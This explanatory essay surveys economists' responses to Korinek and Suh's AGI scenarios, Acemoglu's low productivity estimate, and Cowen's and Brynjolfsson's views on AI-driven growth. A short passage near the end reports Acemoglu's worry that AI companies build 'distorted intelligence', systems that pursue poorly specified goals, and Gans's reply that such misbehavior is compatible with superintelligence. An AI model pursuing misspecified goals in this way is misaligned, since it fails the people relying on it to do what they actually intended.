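# How economists responded to Anton Korinek's AGI scenarios, and the debate over explosive growth

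## Korinek's scenarios for the arrival of AGI, 2023 to March 2024

For about two centuries, output per person in the industrial countries has grown at a roughly constant rate, and the labour share, the part of national income paid for work, has also stayed roughly constant. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) surveyed the economic models in which artificial intelligence breaks one or both of these patterns. They also noted that steady growth is recent, and that the global growth rate has risen over five centuries.

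Economists disagree about whether AI will speed up economic growth again, and two papers from the spring of 2024 show how widely their views range. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Donghyun Suh described scenarios in which machines take over all human work within 5 to 20 years, growth reaches 18 percent a year and wages collapse. Within weeks, Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated that AI would raise productivity by less than 1 percent over a decade.

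Korinek grew up in Austria, where he taught himself programming and studied neural networks as a teenager, according to Sablik (2025), in *Anton Korinek*, an interview for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The curriculum vitae of Korinek (2025) records a 2007 doctorate at Columbia University under Joseph Stiglitz, followed by a decade of work mostly on financial crises and capital flows. In 2015, with AI improving fast and a first child just born, he changed subject. He told his future colleagues in Virginia about the switch before he joined them, as Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, relates. A 2019 chapter with Stiglitz dealt with AI and the distribution of income, and he now heads research on transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic. (Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whatever form it takes.)

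### Three scenarios for the IMF

AI researchers disagreed widely about how AI would develop, and Korinek thought it unwise for governments to plan for a single outcome. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek 2023), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, therefore described three scenarios. Under business as usual, AI raises productivity and automates some cognitive work, while displaced workers move into new jobs that are more productive on average. In the baseline scenario, AI advances gradually and reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI) after 20 years. In the aggressive scenario, the same development takes five years. Both timelines come from Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of the neural-network approach, who conjectured in May 2023 that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away.

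Korinek gave each scenario a probability above 10 percent but called himself highly uncertain. The next year, his October lecture slides, *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (Korinek 2024), again put each above 10 percent, with the fast case now at three to five years.

Korinek gave each of his three scenarios a probability of at least 10 percent. This is a very loose forecast about technology, since it leaves as much as 70 percent unassigned. The 10 percent does not apply to 18 percent growth or collapsing wages, which would require both that AGI arrives and that a particular model of the economy is right. Korinek described his charts of output and wages as illustrations of possibilities, and they show what follows from stated assumptions, whether or not those assumptions hold.

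The definition of AGI also differs between the two publications. In the IMF article it means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can do. In the technical paper with Suh it means AI that can do every human task, including physical ones. The simulations depend on this wider definition, because people would still do any work that machines could not. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, Korinek (2024) says that robots able to do any human task will probably take longer than five years. In a later lecture, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek (2025) put the purely cognitive part of the economy at 10 to 20 percent and said that human-level AI confined to that part would not by itself justify expecting a dramatic takeoff. The five-year scenario, as modelled, is therefore a stress test at the extreme of what Korinek thinks likely.

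### How the model works

Korinek wrote the technical paper "Scenarios for the Transition to AGI" with Suh, who was then his doctoral student. The paper uses a task-based model, in which output comes from many tasks, each done by labour or by capital, and automation moves tasks from labour to capital. Economists had used such models for decades. Korinek and Suh added a ranking of tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. The tasks they ranked are "atomistic", meaning the smallest pieces into which a job can be divided.

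In the paper's model, machines can do every task below an automation frontier, and only people can do the tasks above it. The frontier keeps rising because computing power grows exponentially. Whether machines can eventually do every task depends on whether there is a limit to how complex tasks can be. The paper formalises two views on this question that Korinek had presented side by side in the IMF article.

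One view is that the complexity of human work has no limit. As machines take over simple tasks, people move to harder ones, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. The other view is that the brain is a computing device with finite capacity, so there is a hardest task that a human can do, and automation must eventually pass it if it keeps advancing. New kinds of work would not change this, because any job a person can do falls within the same limit. The AGI scenarios follow from this second view. History so far fits both views, because automation has not yet come near any such limit.

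Next comes the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Below 1, tasks are complements and the scarce ones hold output back. Korinek and Suh set it at 0.5, and at that value their production function reduces to

Y = A / [Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L]

where Y is output, K capital, L labour, Φ the share of tasks that machines can do, and A total factor productivity, or output per unit of labour and capital combined. Their simulated economy starts with K = 4.6, L = 1, A = 0.5 and Φ = 0.608. Output is then 2.14, the wage is 1.40 and the labour share is 66 percent, roughly what it is in reality.

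In the formula, tasks not yet automated limit total output, no matter how productive the automated tasks become. Economists call these limiting tasks weak links. If this economy had infinite capital but people still did 39 percent of the tasks, output would rise only from 2.14 to 3.25. If people did 10 percent of the tasks, the limit would be 50.

### When labour stops being scarce

Automation affects wages in two opposing ways. Using plentiful machines for a task that once needed scarce workers raises output, which makes labour more valuable in other tasks. But the displaced workers move into those remaining tasks, which makes labour less valuable. The first effect is larger early on and the second is larger later, so for a given stock of capital, wages rise and then fall as more tasks are automated.

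Labour earns a premium over capital as long as each automated task has more capital than each human task has labour. The premium disappears when Φ = K/(K + L), which for this economy is 4.6/5.6, or 82 percent. Past that point, some people work on tasks that machines could also do, and they earn the same as machines. Output becomes A(K + L), and the wage equals A. The table applies the formula from the starting point to the threshold, holding capital fixed.

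| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 66% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 46% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 22% |
| 82% and above | 2.80 | 0.50 | 18% |

The wage falls by almost two-thirds well before machines can do everything. If the whole economy is automated but no more machines are built, output rises by only 31 percent.

The 82 percent mark depends only on the ratio of capital to labour. The elasticity of substitution affects how abruptly wages fall. In another example, Korinek and Suh give the economy ten units of capital per unit of labour and an elasticity of 0.2. Wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80 percent of tasks, then drop by about 85 percent. Korinek later showed a chart of this example in a lecture, warning that it was "one specific simulation and specific parameter values".

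The analysis so far holds capital fixed. In the full model, households save, capital grows, and the threshold rises with it, which is why the paper's central image is a race between automation and capital accumulation. The simulated economy starts at 61 percent automation, already past the 58 percent at which the wage would peak if capital stayed at 4.6, so any rise in wages from there has to come from new capital.

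In Korinek and Suh's case of unlimited task complexity, whether workers gain in the long run depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. With their parameters, if it shrinks by 1 percent a year, wages grow by 2 percent a year. Faster automation raises wage growth up to a rate of 9 percent, at which wages grow by 18 percent a year. Beyond that, capital cannot keep up with automation and wage growth declines. If the human share shrinks by more than 18 percent a year, wages fall to the return on capital and stay there, even though some human tasks always remain.

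### The four simulations

In the business-as-usual scenario, the human share of tasks shrinks by 1 percent a year. Output grows at about 2 percent a year, wages rise almost as fast, and the labour share falls slightly.

The baseline AGI simulation automates all tasks in 20 years. Wages grow slightly at first, then collapse before automation is complete, and economic growth settles at 18 percent a year. In the aggressive simulation, full automation takes five years and wages collapse after about three. A static calculation, which leaves out new capital, gives a similar date. If the automated share rises linearly from 61 to 100 percent over five years, it passes the 82 percent threshold for the collapse after 2.7 years. New capital can do little to delay the collapse in so short a time.

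The fourth simulation, which is not in the IMF article, is a bout of automation. Machines quickly take over a large share of tasks, but unlike in the AGI scenarios, humans keep some tasks permanently, for instance for legal or cultural reasons. Wages collapse much as in the aggressive case, but capital keeps accumulating until labour becomes scarce again around year 9, and wages start to rise. An observer in year 4 would have trouble telling from wages alone whether the collapse was permanent.

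### Where the 18 percent comes from

After full automation the economy no longer needs workers in order to grow. Machines produce output, households invest part of it in more machines, and nothing runs short. Economists call this an AK model, because output is just A times K. Its growth rate follows from a standard condition on how households save:

growth = (A − discount rate − depreciation) / risk aversion = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1) / 2 = 18 percent

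The headline figure therefore comes from a simple calculation with four assumed numbers, of which A matters most. In an ordinary growth model, the level of A has no effect on long-run growth. Here it becomes the yearly return on a unit of capital, so a value of 0.5 means that a machine produces half its own value every year indefinitely, no matter how many machines already exist. At the start of the simulation, this return is about 16 percent. If A were 0.3 instead of 0.5, growth would be 8 percent.

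Growth also depends on how much households save. The formula implies that they end up investing 56 percent of output. If they invested 25 percent instead, growth after full automation would be 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 2.5 percent, hardly different from business as usual. Households in Korinek and Suh's model save so much because the return is so high and because they can expect to be far richer later. The model assumes this behaviour and does not test whether real owners of capital would do the same.

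The 18 percent figure therefore carries little information beyond its inputs, though this does not make it absurd. Korinek has not defended it as an estimate. In his later lecture he mentioned the figures of 20 and 50 percent that people cite, said that he had "no idea" which was right, and suggested thinking instead about how long robots and server farms would take to double themselves. Growth of 18 percent means a doubling time of about four years.

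### Fast growth and explosive growth

Explosive growth, in the strict sense, is growth whose rate keeps rising, though people often use the term for any sustained double-digit growth in an advanced economy. None of the four simulations shows explosive growth in the strict sense in the long run. The AGI economies accelerate during the transition and then grow exponentially at a constant 18 percent a year, nine times the usual rate.

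Trammell and Korinek distinguish two kinds of strict explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but output stays finite at every date. In a Type II explosion, also called a growth singularity, modelled output becomes infinite in finite time. Their example is a technology that doubles in one year, again in the next half-year, then in the next quarter-year, and so on, reaching infinity at the end of the second year. A singularity in a model means that growth would accelerate until something outside the model stopped it, not that anyone expects infinite output.

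Korinek and Suh get a singularity only in an extension where machines also do research. Until then A is fixed. Now research raises it, and research too consists of tasks that machines can take over. More capital yields more ideas, which raise output, which pays for more capital. The loop runs away once

Γ / [(1 − Φ)(1 − θ)] > 1

where Γ is the automated share of research tasks, Φ is again the automated share of production tasks, and θ measures how far existing knowledge helps or hinders new discoveries. A negative θ means that ideas get harder to find. The most extensive study that Trammell and Korinek cite puts the corresponding parameter at about −2. With that value, and machines doing 80 percent of production tasks, the explosion starts once they do more than 60 percent of research tasks. At today's 61 percent of production tasks (in the model's calibration) even complete automation of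 research would not be enough.

In the paper's illustration, the singularity comes shortly after year 10. Wages go to infinity along with output, because a worker always earns at least A, the technology level, which also goes to infinity. Labour's share of output still shrinks. The extension thus reverses the main model's gloomiest finding, since workers get rich even though their labour is no longer scarce.

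But it rests on an assumption more favorable to growth than the rest of the paper does. For tractability, Korinek and Suh raise the elasticity of substitution from 0.5 to 1, which makes bottlenecks less severe. In the survey by Trammell and Korinek, if research tasks are complements and some still need people, human researchers limit technological progress, and accumulating capital cannot produce explosive growth at realistic values of θ. Korinek and Suh also expect that scarce resources would eventually slow both production and research, but they leave modeling both forces to others.

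### Scarce resources and jobs kept for people

A separate extension adds a factor that nobody can reproduce, such as land, minerals or energy, and gives it 10 percent of income. Each new machine then has less of the fixed resource to work with, so the return on capital falls until further saving is not worthwhile, and growth stops unless technology improves. Unbounded task complexity, which gives people an endless supply of work, no longer keeps wages rising. Even with automation at a business-as-usual pace, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25. In the end the wage equals the discount rate plus depreciation, or 0.14 on the paper's numbers, compared with 0.50 in the AGI scenarios without the resource.

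Korinek and Suh also drop the assumption that all workers and all machines are alike. If people differ in the hardest task they can perform, automation overtakes them one after another. Workers whose hardest task has been automated earn the same return as a machine, while the pay of the shrinking group who can do harder tasks may rise without limit. If chips can perform only the newly automated tasks, wages fall while the chips accumulate, then recover once the displaced workers have all moved to other work.

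In the last extension, a society may choose to reserve some jobs for people after machines can do them. Korinek and Megan Juelfs had earlier called these "nostalgic jobs", giving priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. They doubted that all of them would last, since human judges may become hard to defend if machines prove fairer. In the model, a government that wants wages to grow as fast as possible lets automation run freely for the first 14 years of the baseline AGI scenario, then holds it to the 9 percent pace at which capital can keep up. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but grows, and in the simulation it eventually comes close to everything that full automation would have produced.

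## Acemoglu's estimate of a small effect, and the dispute over its inputs

While Korinek and Suh asked what would happen if machines could do everything, Acemoglu (2024) estimated how much AI of roughly the present kind would add to the American economy in ten years. *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated in the spring of 2024 and later appeared in the journal *Economic Policy*, put the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) at no more than 0.66 percent for the whole decade.

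Acemoglu used the task-based framework he had developed with Pascual Restrepo. Korinek and Suh built on the same framework, and both papers set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5, so Acemoglu's small estimate does not come from an unusual model.

Acemoglu was mainly arguing with commercial forecasters. Goldman Sachs expected AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to US productivity growth over a decade. The McKinsey Global Institute expected AI and other automation to add 1.5 to 3.4 points a year to GDP growth in advanced economies.

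### Hulten's theorem

The estimate rests on a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. If a task makes up 2 percent of GDP and becomes 10 percent cheaper to perform, productivity in the whole economy rises by 0.2 percent. Added up over all the tasks that AI affects, this gives

gain in TFP = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The sum leaves out knock-on effects, such as workers moving to other jobs. In a competitive economy, workers and capital are already where they produce most, so moving a few of them adds almost nothing to output. This holds only for small changes. A large change alters the shares of GDP as it proceeds, so the formula would not work for an economy's whole transition to AGI.

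### Where the inputs come from

For the share of tasks, Acemoglu used a study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who had asked the language model GPT-4 to rate 19,265 tasks from an American database of occupations. The ratings gave the fraction of each task that AI could do, counting software that developers had not yet built on top of language models. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could do more than half of it. Weighted by pay, these tasks made up 20 percent of the economy.

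Many of these tasks would cost more to automate than firms would save. Maja Svanberg and colleagues had estimated that firms could profitably automate 23 percent of the tasks exposed to computer vision within ten years. Acemoglu applied this figure to all kinds of AI. He admitted that this was "not an innocuous step", but he had no other source. The affected share of GDP is then 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6 percent.

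The cost saving is an average from two experiments. In one, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, office workers finished short writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. In the other, by Erik Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, an AI assistant made customer-service staff about 14 percent faster. The average is 27 percent of labour costs. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the industries concerned, so the overall saving is 14.4 percent, and

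0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

That is less than 0.07 of a percentage point a year. A third experiment found that programmers finished a set task 56 percent faster with an AI tool. Acemoglu left it out of the main estimate because the task was so narrow, and including it would give 0.89 percent. The average also mixes two measures. The 14 percent is a gain in output per hour, but the 40 percent is a cut in working time, which means 67 percent more output per hour. Using the same measure for both raises the result only to about 0.8 percent.

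Acemoglu thought 0.66 percent was probably too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Easy tasks, such as boiling an egg, have a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Finding the cause of a persistent cough has neither, so AI has to learn it from what doctors usually do and will tend to perform like an average doctor. Acemoglu classified about 73 percent of the exposed tasks as easy and assumed a labour saving of 7 percent in the hard ones, half of what the customer-service study found, which lowered the estimated gain to 0.53 percent. No experiment measured the 7 percent saving, and he called these assumptions speculative.

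### GDP, wages and harmful uses

Higher productivity attracts investment, so GDP rises by more than TFP. If the capital stock grows in step, GDP gains 0.93 percent over ten years with the hard tasks and 1.16 percent without them. If AI sets off an investment boom like those of earlier automation technologies, the gains are 1.40 and 1.56 percent. The extra investment in a boom comes out of consumption, so it makes people no better off.

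Acemoglu estimated that average wages would rise by 1 percent or less over the decade and that capital's share of income would grow by about 0.3 percentage points. He found little change in inequality between groups of workers, because exposure to AI is spread more evenly than exposure to earlier automation, which mostly affected workers without college degrees. Women with little education may still lose slightly.

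He also warned that some of what AI adds to GDP may do harm. Social media companies earn money from users, many of whom would pay to have everyone they know leave the platform. He extended one study of such users to digital advertising and cyberattacks, and calculated that new AI-driven activities of this kind could add 2 percent to GDP while reducing welfare by 0.72 percent.

### What the footnote says about Korinek and Suh

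In the first footnote of the published paper, Acemoglu writes that Korinek and Suh "predict" baseline GDP growth of 100 percent over the next ten years and "entertain the possibility" of much more in the aggressive case, such as 300 percent. Growth of 100 percent over ten years is 7.2 percent a year, and growth of 300 percent is 14.9 percent a year. Both are below the long-run rate of 18 percent because the first ten years include the transition.

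The simulations in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) are illustrations, not predictions. They appear under the heading "Numerical Illustration", and their dates for full automation come from Hinton. The paper's use of "baseline" did invite readers to take them as predictions, since the word usually means the case a forecaster thinks most likely. In the paper it means only the slower of the two AGI scenarios, and the footnote does not mention business as usual.

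### The channels left out

In Acemoglu's framework, AI can take over tasks from people, help people with their tasks, improve the machines in tasks that are already automated, or create new tasks. His estimate covers only the first two and leaves out any effect of AI on science. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technological progress, objected in 2024 that the estimate left out the most important ways AI could raise growth.

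Acemoglu left out improvements to existing machines because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software perform. Tabarrok answered that the neural-network design behind chatbots also runs robots and self-driving cars and detects credit-card fraud. He added that much of the growth of the second industrial revolution came from better ways of doing what machines already did, such as making steel. Capital earns about 43 percent of income in private business. Hulten's theorem therefore implies that TFP would rise by 0.86 percent, more than Acemoglu's whole estimate, if AI made existing machines 2 percent more productive over ten years.

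Acemoglu agrees that the gains from new tasks could exceed those from doing existing work more cheaply. He leaves them out of his estimate because they are hard to measure and because he thinks the industry is focused on automation and on making money from personal data. Tabarrok considered it one-sided that Acemoglu put a number on harmful new tasks but not on useful ones. Acemoglu's defence is coherent, but it is a judgement about what technology companies will do, and nothing in the model supports it.

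Acemoglu also thought that large-scale scientific advances from AI were unlikely to matter within ten years, but he gave the point only one sentence. Tabarrok considered this the largest omission, because better research tools speed up the research that produces better tools. The same loop produces the singularity in Korinek and Suh's extension. The ten-year horizon supports Acemoglu's view, since a discovery raises GDP only after firms have turned it into products. But he did not estimate the effect of such advances, so he had little basis for calling his total an upper bound.

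Acemoglu replied to his critics generally in an interview for MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* (2024). He said he had tried to be transparent about what the estimate included, and that it was "completely fine" if people thought the excluded effects were large or his numbers for the included ones were too modest. He conceded less to critics who expected further growth from displaced workers moving to better uses, saying that such reallocation typically brings only small benefits.

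### The same formula with other inputs

In *AI and Growth* (June 2024), Philippe Aghion, a French growth theorist, and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's formula but chose different inputs, based on their own reading of the empirical literature. Their estimate was ten times his. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator from the Stone Center at MIT, Acemoglu's university, shows the two estimates side by side.

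| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those profitable to automate | 23% | 50% |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour share in exposed work | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

None of Aghion and Bunel's inputs is extreme, but three are moderately higher than Acemoglu's, and together they make the estimate ten times as large. The share of exposed tasks contributes the most to the difference. Aghion and Bunel also made a separate estimate, based on earlier technological revolutions, of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of added productivity growth a year. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), a later study of 65 American industries, put AI's contribution at up to 0.9 points a year.

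Acemoglu's estimate is therefore at the low end even among economists who reason as he does. Still, a gain of 0.68 points a year is far below explosive growth by any definition. It is about a tenth of the 7.2 percent in the footnote.

### Inputs from the AI of 2023

The experiments behind the 27 percent saving tested tools from 2023 or earlier, such as ChatGPT-3.5 in Noy and Zhang's study. Tabarrok thought it strange to assume that such results would hold for ten years, and asked how many 2018 estimates of exposure to AI would have included graphic design or creative writing. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog analysis, points to the same weakness. It compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of the company Anthropic and traces the entire difference in results to the gain per task.

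Suppose AI became so good and so cheap that every exposed task was worth automating, with the other inputs unchanged. The 23 percent becomes 100 percent:

0.20 × 1.00 × 0.144 = 0.029, or 2.9 percent

The gain is now more than four times as large, though still only about 0.3 percentage points a year. Better AI would presumably also raise the saving per task and the number of exposed tasks, and these increases would compound because the formula multiplies its inputs.

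Acemoglu had considered faster progress. He estimated that if computer vision got 10 percent cheaper every year, the profitable share would be 30 percent and the total gain about 0.9 percent. But he expected adoption to be the main obstacle. Fewer than 1.5 percent of American firms had invested in AI in 2019, and one study of earlier digital technologies had predicted that the gains would take at least 20 years to appear.

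Aggregate data so far are consistent with Acemoglu's estimate. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) found that AI use was growing rapidly but that most firms used it lightly or not at all. AI's effect on aggregate productivity appeared small, and they attributed a recent pickup in productivity mostly to causes that predate generative AI. This is weak evidence about the rest of the decade, because a technology that takes years to spread would show a small effect at this stage even if its eventual effect were large.

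### Acemoglu's position in 2026

In June 2026, Acemoglu still expected AI to raise TFP by about 0.55 percent over a decade, with about 5 percent of tasks profitably automated and GDP up by 1 to 1.5 percent (Lichtenberg 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*). He said AGI would change his estimate, because for really large gains from automation "we really, really need something close to AGI". He therefore considered AGI "not just a theoretical issue" but directly relevant to productivity forecasts.

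Acemoglu doubted that AGI was close. He argued that current models cannot read social situations or connect distant ideas, and that they fail where human judgement matters most. These are impressions from an interview, not measurements, but his forecast now depends heavily on them. If they are wrong, his small estimate no longer applies, by his own account.

Despite his doubts about growth, Acemoglu called AI "potentially very important and transformative" in an October 2026 exchange with the economist Joshua Gans, and wanted democratic institutions to decide its direction. He suggested that the AI companies might be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence. By this he meant systems that pursue poorly specified goals and break down as people demand more of them. Gans (2026) replied in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* that a system can be both distorted and superintelligent.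 If he is right, AI misbehavior does not show that AGI is far away.

### How far the two papers disagree

In his conclusion, Acemoglu writes that nobody can completely rule out AI revolutionising the whole economy, but that there is no evidence of it so far and he does not address that possibility. Korinek and Suh write almost entirely about it. Acemoglu asks how much the economy would grow if AI profitably took on about 5 percent of work, with savings like those in the early experiments. These are different questions, so a reader could accept both answers. In a later paper with Charles Jones and others, Korinek includes a modest scenario close to Acemoglu's estimate.

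The models do conflict on how much automation saves. At the start of Korinek and Suh's simulation, a unit of labour costs 1.40 and a unit of capital that can do the same work costs 0.16, so automating a task cuts its cost by almost 90 percent, compared with 14.4 percent in Acemoglu's estimate. The difference matters long before AGI. If machines in their model took over human tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP, output would rise by about 6 percent with capital held fixed, nine times Acemoglu's figure. With Acemoglu's saving, even AI that affected every task in the economy would add only 14.4 percent over a decade.

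Part of this gap arises because automation is the only source of growth in Korinek and Suh's main model, so it has to account for all of the 2 percent annual growth in their business-as-usual scenario. Acemoglu estimates only the growth that AI adds to growth from other sources. But he bases his estimate of the savings from AI on tools that helped people work faster, and a machine that replaced them altogether could save far more.

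They also differ on how likely AGI is. Acemoglu considers 0.66 percent a likely upper bound for the next ten years. That can be right only if AGI does not arrive and spread through the economy in that time. Korinek gave the five-year scenario a probability above 10 percent. Neither paper gives much argument for its position on this.

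## Cowen, Brynjolfsson and the charge that economics underrates AI

Acemoglu expects little growth from AI because he thinks its capabilities will be limited. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University and co-author of the blog Marginal Revolution, expects very capable AI but still forecasts modest growth. If he is right, even someone who knew exactly how capable AI would become would know little about future growth. His optimism about the technology comes from people who work on it. When Korinek and Suh released their scenarios, he posted the abstract and asked whether the paper was the best on the subject so far.

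### Half a percentage point a year

In an August 2023 Bloomberg column, excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The economic impact of AI*, Cowen guessed that advanced AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual US growth. In February 2025, he put the figure at half a point in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (Cowen 2025), still "very much a guess". In the online description of his May 2026 talk, reproduced in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), growth rises from about 2 to about 2.5 percent.

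AI improved enormously over those three years, but the forecast hardly moved. That fits Cowen's reasoning that things other than intelligence hold growth back. It also means that only growth figures can count against him, however much AI advances.

An extra half a percentage point of growth a year adds about 5 percent to GDP over a decade, compared with the 0.9 to 1.6 percent Acemoglu estimated. Cowen calculated that over fifty years, American income per head, then close to $80,000, would reach almost $215,000 with 2 percent growth and almost $275,000 with 2.5 percent. The Industrial Revolution changed the world because growth continued for so long. Cowen pointed out that British growth averaged about 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780 and only 2.4 percent in its best period, from 1831 to 1873.

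### What would hold growth back

One of Cowen's arguments is cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s. A string quartet needs as many players as it did in Mozart's time, but their pay has to keep up with pay in industries where productivity has grown. Sectors that improve slowly therefore become more expensive and take up a growing share of the economy. If AI made the goods and services from a fifth of the economy free, and people kept consuming in the same proportions, the workers and machines released could produce a one-time increase of a quarter in total output.

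Much of the slow part of the economy is government or depends on government money, and Cowen expects it to adopt AI late and badly. He tells doubters to sit in on a meeting of a university's faculty senate. Few people want a quartet without players, but AI could do much of a university's administration, and a good deal of teaching and medicine too. Cost disease limits growth only as long as AI stays out of the slow sectors, so this argument depends on Cowen being right that their institutions will be slow to adopt it.

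Cowen gives the example of medicine, where patients would still have to wait for the Food and Drug Administration to approve new drugs even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for them. Some managers will be slow to adopt AI, and some employees will hate it. Electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread, and he expects AI to spread faster than that, but not as fast as its developers think.

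The best counterexample is East Asia. Some economies there grew by around 10 percent a year or more at their peak in the twentieth century, even though they too had slow officials and reluctant employees. They were copying technology that already existed elsewhere, which is easier than inventing it. But an economy with very capable AI might be in a similar position, with far more finished designs than it had put to use.

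Cowen also argues that other inputs become tighter constraints as AI improves. He told *The Economist*, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, that a very strong AI would run up against "the weaknesses of the other factors". He mentioned energy, data, regulation and "human stupidity". In the extreme case, the worst performer sets the productivity of the whole team. Economists call this the O-ring model, after the seal that failed on the space shuttle *Challenger*. When people and AI work together, the worst performer will soon be human, and Cowen thinks most of the additional intelligence will then go to waste. He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more than others.

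This assumes that a person stays on the team. Cowen makes an exception for specialised calculations that machines do alone, and in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios that exception applies to the entire economy. The evidence on IQ and wages has the same weakness, because it comes from people who work with other people.

Cowen's argument from history is more cautious. American growth has rarely been far from 2 percent a year, despite enormous changes in technology, and he admits that he cannot fully explain why. He advises anyone else who cannot explain it to distrust forecasts far from 2 percent. This is reasonable for the United States, but global growth has accelerated over the past five centuries.

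### What markets expect

Cowen's last argument is that traders know about AGI, yet market prices give no sign that they expect a rapid transformation. Interest rates should be a good signal because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto include interest rates and share prices among the indicators to watch in their research agenda, *The Economics of Transformative AI*.

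In Korinek and Suh's model, growth of 18 percent comes with a return on capital of 40 percent a year after depreciation. Long-term interest rates are far lower, so investors are clearly not counting on the AGI scenarios. But they could give those scenarios a 10 percent chance with little visible effect on rates. Even if investors thought a bond would be worthless in a world with AGI, that chance would lower its price today by only 10 percent. For a bond that pays once, in 30 years, this raises the yield by about a third of a percentage point a year. Market prices are therefore good evidence against confident predictions of AGI, but poor evidence against the probabilities Korinek gave.

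### AI as a larger population

The most serious objection to Cowen starts from the fact that software can be copied. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written of a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning millions of systems that each think 10 to 100 times faster than a person. Economically, this resembles a huge increase in skilled workers. In standard growth models, more workers produce more output, and in many, more researchers also speed up technological progress.

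Cowen replies that the development of Korea, China and India brought a vast number of educated people into the world economy, yet US growth was higher in the 1960s than it has been since. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether a large rise in population would drive growth, Cowen said this was too much of a one-factor model.

The history is weaker evidence than it looks for the claim that more talent makes little difference to growth. If ideas are getting harder to find, US growth would have slowed even more without the additional foreign researchers. And most of the new talent worked in Korea, China and India, where growth was very fast for decades. These countries were also catching up, so their record does not show how much more talent would raise growth in an economy already at the frontier.

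### Brynjolfsson's work with Korinek

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, has been one of Korinek's closest collaborators. In May 2023, ten months before the AGI scenarios, the two men and Martin Baily published a much more conventional estimate. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, sets out its assumptions. Generative AI makes cognitive workers 30 percent more productive, and cognitive work makes up about 60 percent of the economy, so

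0.30 × 0.60 = 0.18, or 18 percent

spread over ten years. Faster innovation then adds another percentage point of growth every year. Together these come to about 2.8 points a year in the first decade, and output nearly doubles in twenty years, whereas the official projection had productivity rising by a third.

Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's gain per worker is close to Acemoglu's 27 percent saving in labour costs. The main difference is that they applied theirs to 60 percent of the economy, while he applied his to 4.6 percent. They offered the calculation as an example and assumed that practically all cognitive workers would benefit within ten years, so it leaves out the slow adoption that both Acemoglu and Cowen insist on.

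In March 2024, economists met at Asilomar in California for a workshop on transformative AI, and Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal drew on its discussions when writing their research agenda. They asked which inputs would limit growth, who would hold power, and how people would find meaning if they no longer had to work. In September 2025 the three held a conference at Stanford for the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which led to a volume with the same title as the agenda.

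Brynjolfsson opened the conference by asking participants to "suspend disbelief" and assume that transformative AI already existed, as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek recount in their introduction to *The Economics of Transformative AI*. Not all of the sixteen resulting studies predict explosive growth, even in the loose sense. Benjamin Jones found constraints like those Cowen describes, since research would still have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and users, however intelligent AI became. The editors call such bottlenecks a recurring theme that tempers predictions of explosive growth. Pascual Restrepo concluded, in line with Korinek's fears about wages, that labour's share of income would approach zero and wages would tend towards the cost of the computing power that could do the same work.

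Brynjolfsson has told *Fortune* that many of Acemoglu's productivity projections puzzle him (Lichtenberg 2026, *We are driving in the fog*). But his recent work is mostly about jobs. With the payroll company ADP, he runs a dashboard that follows 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations. It shows employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI shrinking by more than 4 percent a year, while the labour market as a whole looks calm. The cause is uncertain. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted AI.

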